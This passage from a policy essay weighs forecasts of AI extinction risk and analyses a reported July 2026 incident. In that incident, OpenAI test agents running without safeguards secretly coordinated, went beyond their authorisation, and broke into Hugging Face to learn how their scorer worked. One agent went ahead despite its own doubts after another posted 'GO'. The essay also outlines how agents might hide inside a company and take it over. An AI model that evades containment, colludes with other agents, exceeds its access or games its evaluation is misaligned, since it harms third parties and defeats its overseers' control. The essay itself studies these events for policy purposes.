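The arithmetic also shows why it can be worth gathering evidence before acting. Suppose the precaution always works, but officials think the probability of disaster is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. Acting at once saves 2.1 units on average and costs 1, for a net gain of 1.1. If officials could find out which figure is right, they would act only at 2%. They would then gain 3 units half the time and nothing otherwise, or 1.5 on average. An investigation that settles the question is therefore worth up to 0.4 units, as long as the disaster doesn't happen while they wait. This is a good argument for the reporting rules that both groups favour.

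Even people who accept this rule can disagree about how well the precaution works and, above all, about who should supply the probability.

### Where the probabilities come from

The Forecasting Research Institute gathered some of the best-known estimates in a tournament in late 2022. AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, spent months making predictions and trying to change one another's minds. Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider it the best exercise of its kind, report these estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

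| Group | Lower quarter of estimates ends at | Median | Upper quarter starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

If the disaster in the example were extinction, the median AI expert would take the precaution, but the median superforecaster wouldn't, even if it always worked. Actual extinction would do far more than 200 times as much harm as most precautions, so even a much lower probability could justify acting. The decision would then depend on whether the true probability is one in a thousand or one in a million, which is even harder to judge.

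Estimates also depend on the question and on who answers it. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers four times between 2016 and 2024, and its *FAQ* explains the methods. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a meeting on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent human disempowerment by 2100, with answers from 5% to 95%. Most had presumably chosen this work because they already thought the risk was high.

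The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a panel survey from May and June 2026 in which experts estimated the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate for this happening by 2100 was 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly, so part of the disagreement about catastrophe is about the speed of progress.

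The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Superforecasters therefore don't seem generally complacent about AI, though in the earlier tournament they were more sceptical than experts about extinction.

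### The case against using them, and the reply

Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid strike from physics and the frequency of small ones. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters have no similar basis for estimating the chance of extinction by AI, because nothing like it has happened and nobody has a reliable theory of how it would. They call the estimates forecasters make anyway "feelings dressed up as numbers".

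Even a forecaster with an excellent record on elections and wars could be exaggerating one-in-a-million dangers ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. By one common scoring method, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before we could be 95% sure that the more accurate one would score better.

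Critics of these forecasts also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to go into AI safety or forecasting. Their strongest objection is that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and a forecaster's hunch isn't one. People who lose access to an openly released model, for example, can fairly ask for more justification than the median of a set of forecasts.

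*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends stated probabilities because they make people accountable. Readers can check who has been right about AI progress, which they can't do with a vague warning that something "might" happen. This is a real advantage for forecasts that can be checked within a year or two, but much less of one for forecasts of extinction, since someone can predict AI test scores well and still be badly wrong about loss of control.

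Uncertainty doesn't automatically favour doing nothing. In a comment on AI as Normal Technology, Aryeh Englander asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could distrust the forecasts and still be confident that restricting AI would probably make things worse. Officials can't avoid judging how likely a harm is by refusing to state a probability. If they decline to spend 1 unit on a precaution that would certainly prevent a loss of 200, they are acting as if the probability of that loss were below 0.5%.

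It seems most reasonable for officials to check whether their decision changes across the whole range of estimates. The tournament's figures run from near zero to 12%, so the half-effective precaution saves between almost nothing and 12 units for each unit spent. A reporting rule that costs a hundredth as much would be easier to defend across most of that range. For an expensive restriction, officials should ask for the reasoning behind the high estimates and give little weight to the numbers alone.

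### What happened in July 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel finished answering on 10 June 2026, a month before agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit known software flaws. Each agent had to attack a program and retrieve a hidden string of characters to prove it had succeeded. OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards in its public products to see the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible.

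In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, outside researchers Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate discovered a way to leave messages for one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they got it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

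The known damage was limited. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* reported that the intruder reached several credentials and a small set of internal data, and that Hugging Face found no changes to its public models. Much of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company had since changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach someone within minutes on any day.

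OpenAI's security staff didn't connect the attack to their own agents until 20 July. An internal team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission as early as late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this behavior was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several warning signs.

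The outside investigation was valuable but narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators took no fee, but they accepted free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. With six days at the company and more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse, they relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation adds that they did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the break-in.

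### Misdirected agents or poor security?

Some people think the main lesson is that OpenAI was careless. Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* argued that this test asks agents to break into servers, and that the real problem was the company's "sloppiness". The law professor Klonick's *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) said that OpenAI had disabled its own safeguards, set up its containment badly and then described the result as a sign of how powerful its models were. She thinks the evidence shows "ordinary firms that cut corners".

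Both wrote in July, and OpenAI's later report strongly supports their criticism. The company found that its usual monitoring, which it hadn't applied to this test, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In a later experiment, agents run with the instructions and controls from OpenAI's public chatbot were over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them.

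Others see the break-in as evidence that agents can pursue the wrong aim together. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the agents were "rogue" in that they did something clearly unintended, though not because they had developed malicious goals. The August reports support this reading too. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, but not to attack another company or pool their work. One agent wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm, paused, and went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Other agents refused to take part. Unauthorised messages between agents had also become more common during training, so the behaviour didn't begin with the hacking test.

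These readings are compatible. Better security might have stopped the agents, but poor security doesn't explain why hundreds of them tried to get out. An expert quoted in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into Hugging Face* likewise said the incident showed both considerable autonomy and a security failure.

The readings lead to different predictions. If isolation was the only problem, agents should cause little trouble once companies build better test environments. If training taught them to cheat and collude, they may do so wherever they have access to other systems. OpenAI suspects that the unauthorised messages came from training in which it had let agents work together. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes testing such explanations by removing part of the training data and seeing whether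 the behaviour changes. Outsiders would need the company's help to do this.

The choice between these readings also affects the law. The day after OpenAI admitted its role, two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to report safety incidents and be able to shut their systems down. Klonick objects that a kill switch addresses machines that are too powerful, when the problem was a careless company. The timing supports her, because OpenAI took eleven days to notice the agents but could stop them once it did. She would rather have incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain their models, and liability for harm to third parties. Casper and colleagues had already recommended much of this on other grounds, so Congress could adopt those measures without first deciding which reading is right.

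### From a break-in to extinction

Neither reading gives much support to a claim about extinction. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they mostly made little effort to hide from people. To threaten humanity, agents would have to avoid detection for much longer, gain control of resources that people couldn't cut off, and have a reason and the means to kill on an enormous scale. The break-in provides some evidence that agents can escape their limits and cooperate, but almost none about whether they would meet those conditions.

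Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, is more alarmed. Writing for herself, she said the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that this could let them take control of the company and eventually much else. Her opinion deserves attention because she read the transcripts, but they can't show whether the later steps would follow.

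An essay in the Breakthrough Journal argues that the debate should focus on catastrophic risks rather than existential ones, though its two authors say they have no special expertise in AI. It cites a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there aren't enough usable warheads, although such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people. The July break-in is more relevant to catastrophic risks than to existential ones, since skilled agents could attack hospitals or power grids without planning to take over the world.

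The security reading isn't especially reassuring either. If ordinary precautions make an attack 100 times less likely, they still only help when companies take them, and a company that cuts corners in testing today may do the same with a far more dangerous system.

Suppose the break-in was three times as likely to happen if AI is on course to escape human control as if it isn't. Someone who had put the chance of such an escape at 1% should raise it to about 3%, while someone who had put it at 0.01% should raise it to 0.03%. They would still disagree by a factor of about 100. The new evidence would matter most to someone who began at 0.4%, because their estimate would rise to about 1.2% and cross the 1% threshold for the half-effective precaution. But the factor of three is also a judgement, and someone who blames the break-in entirely on OpenAI's security might put it close to one.
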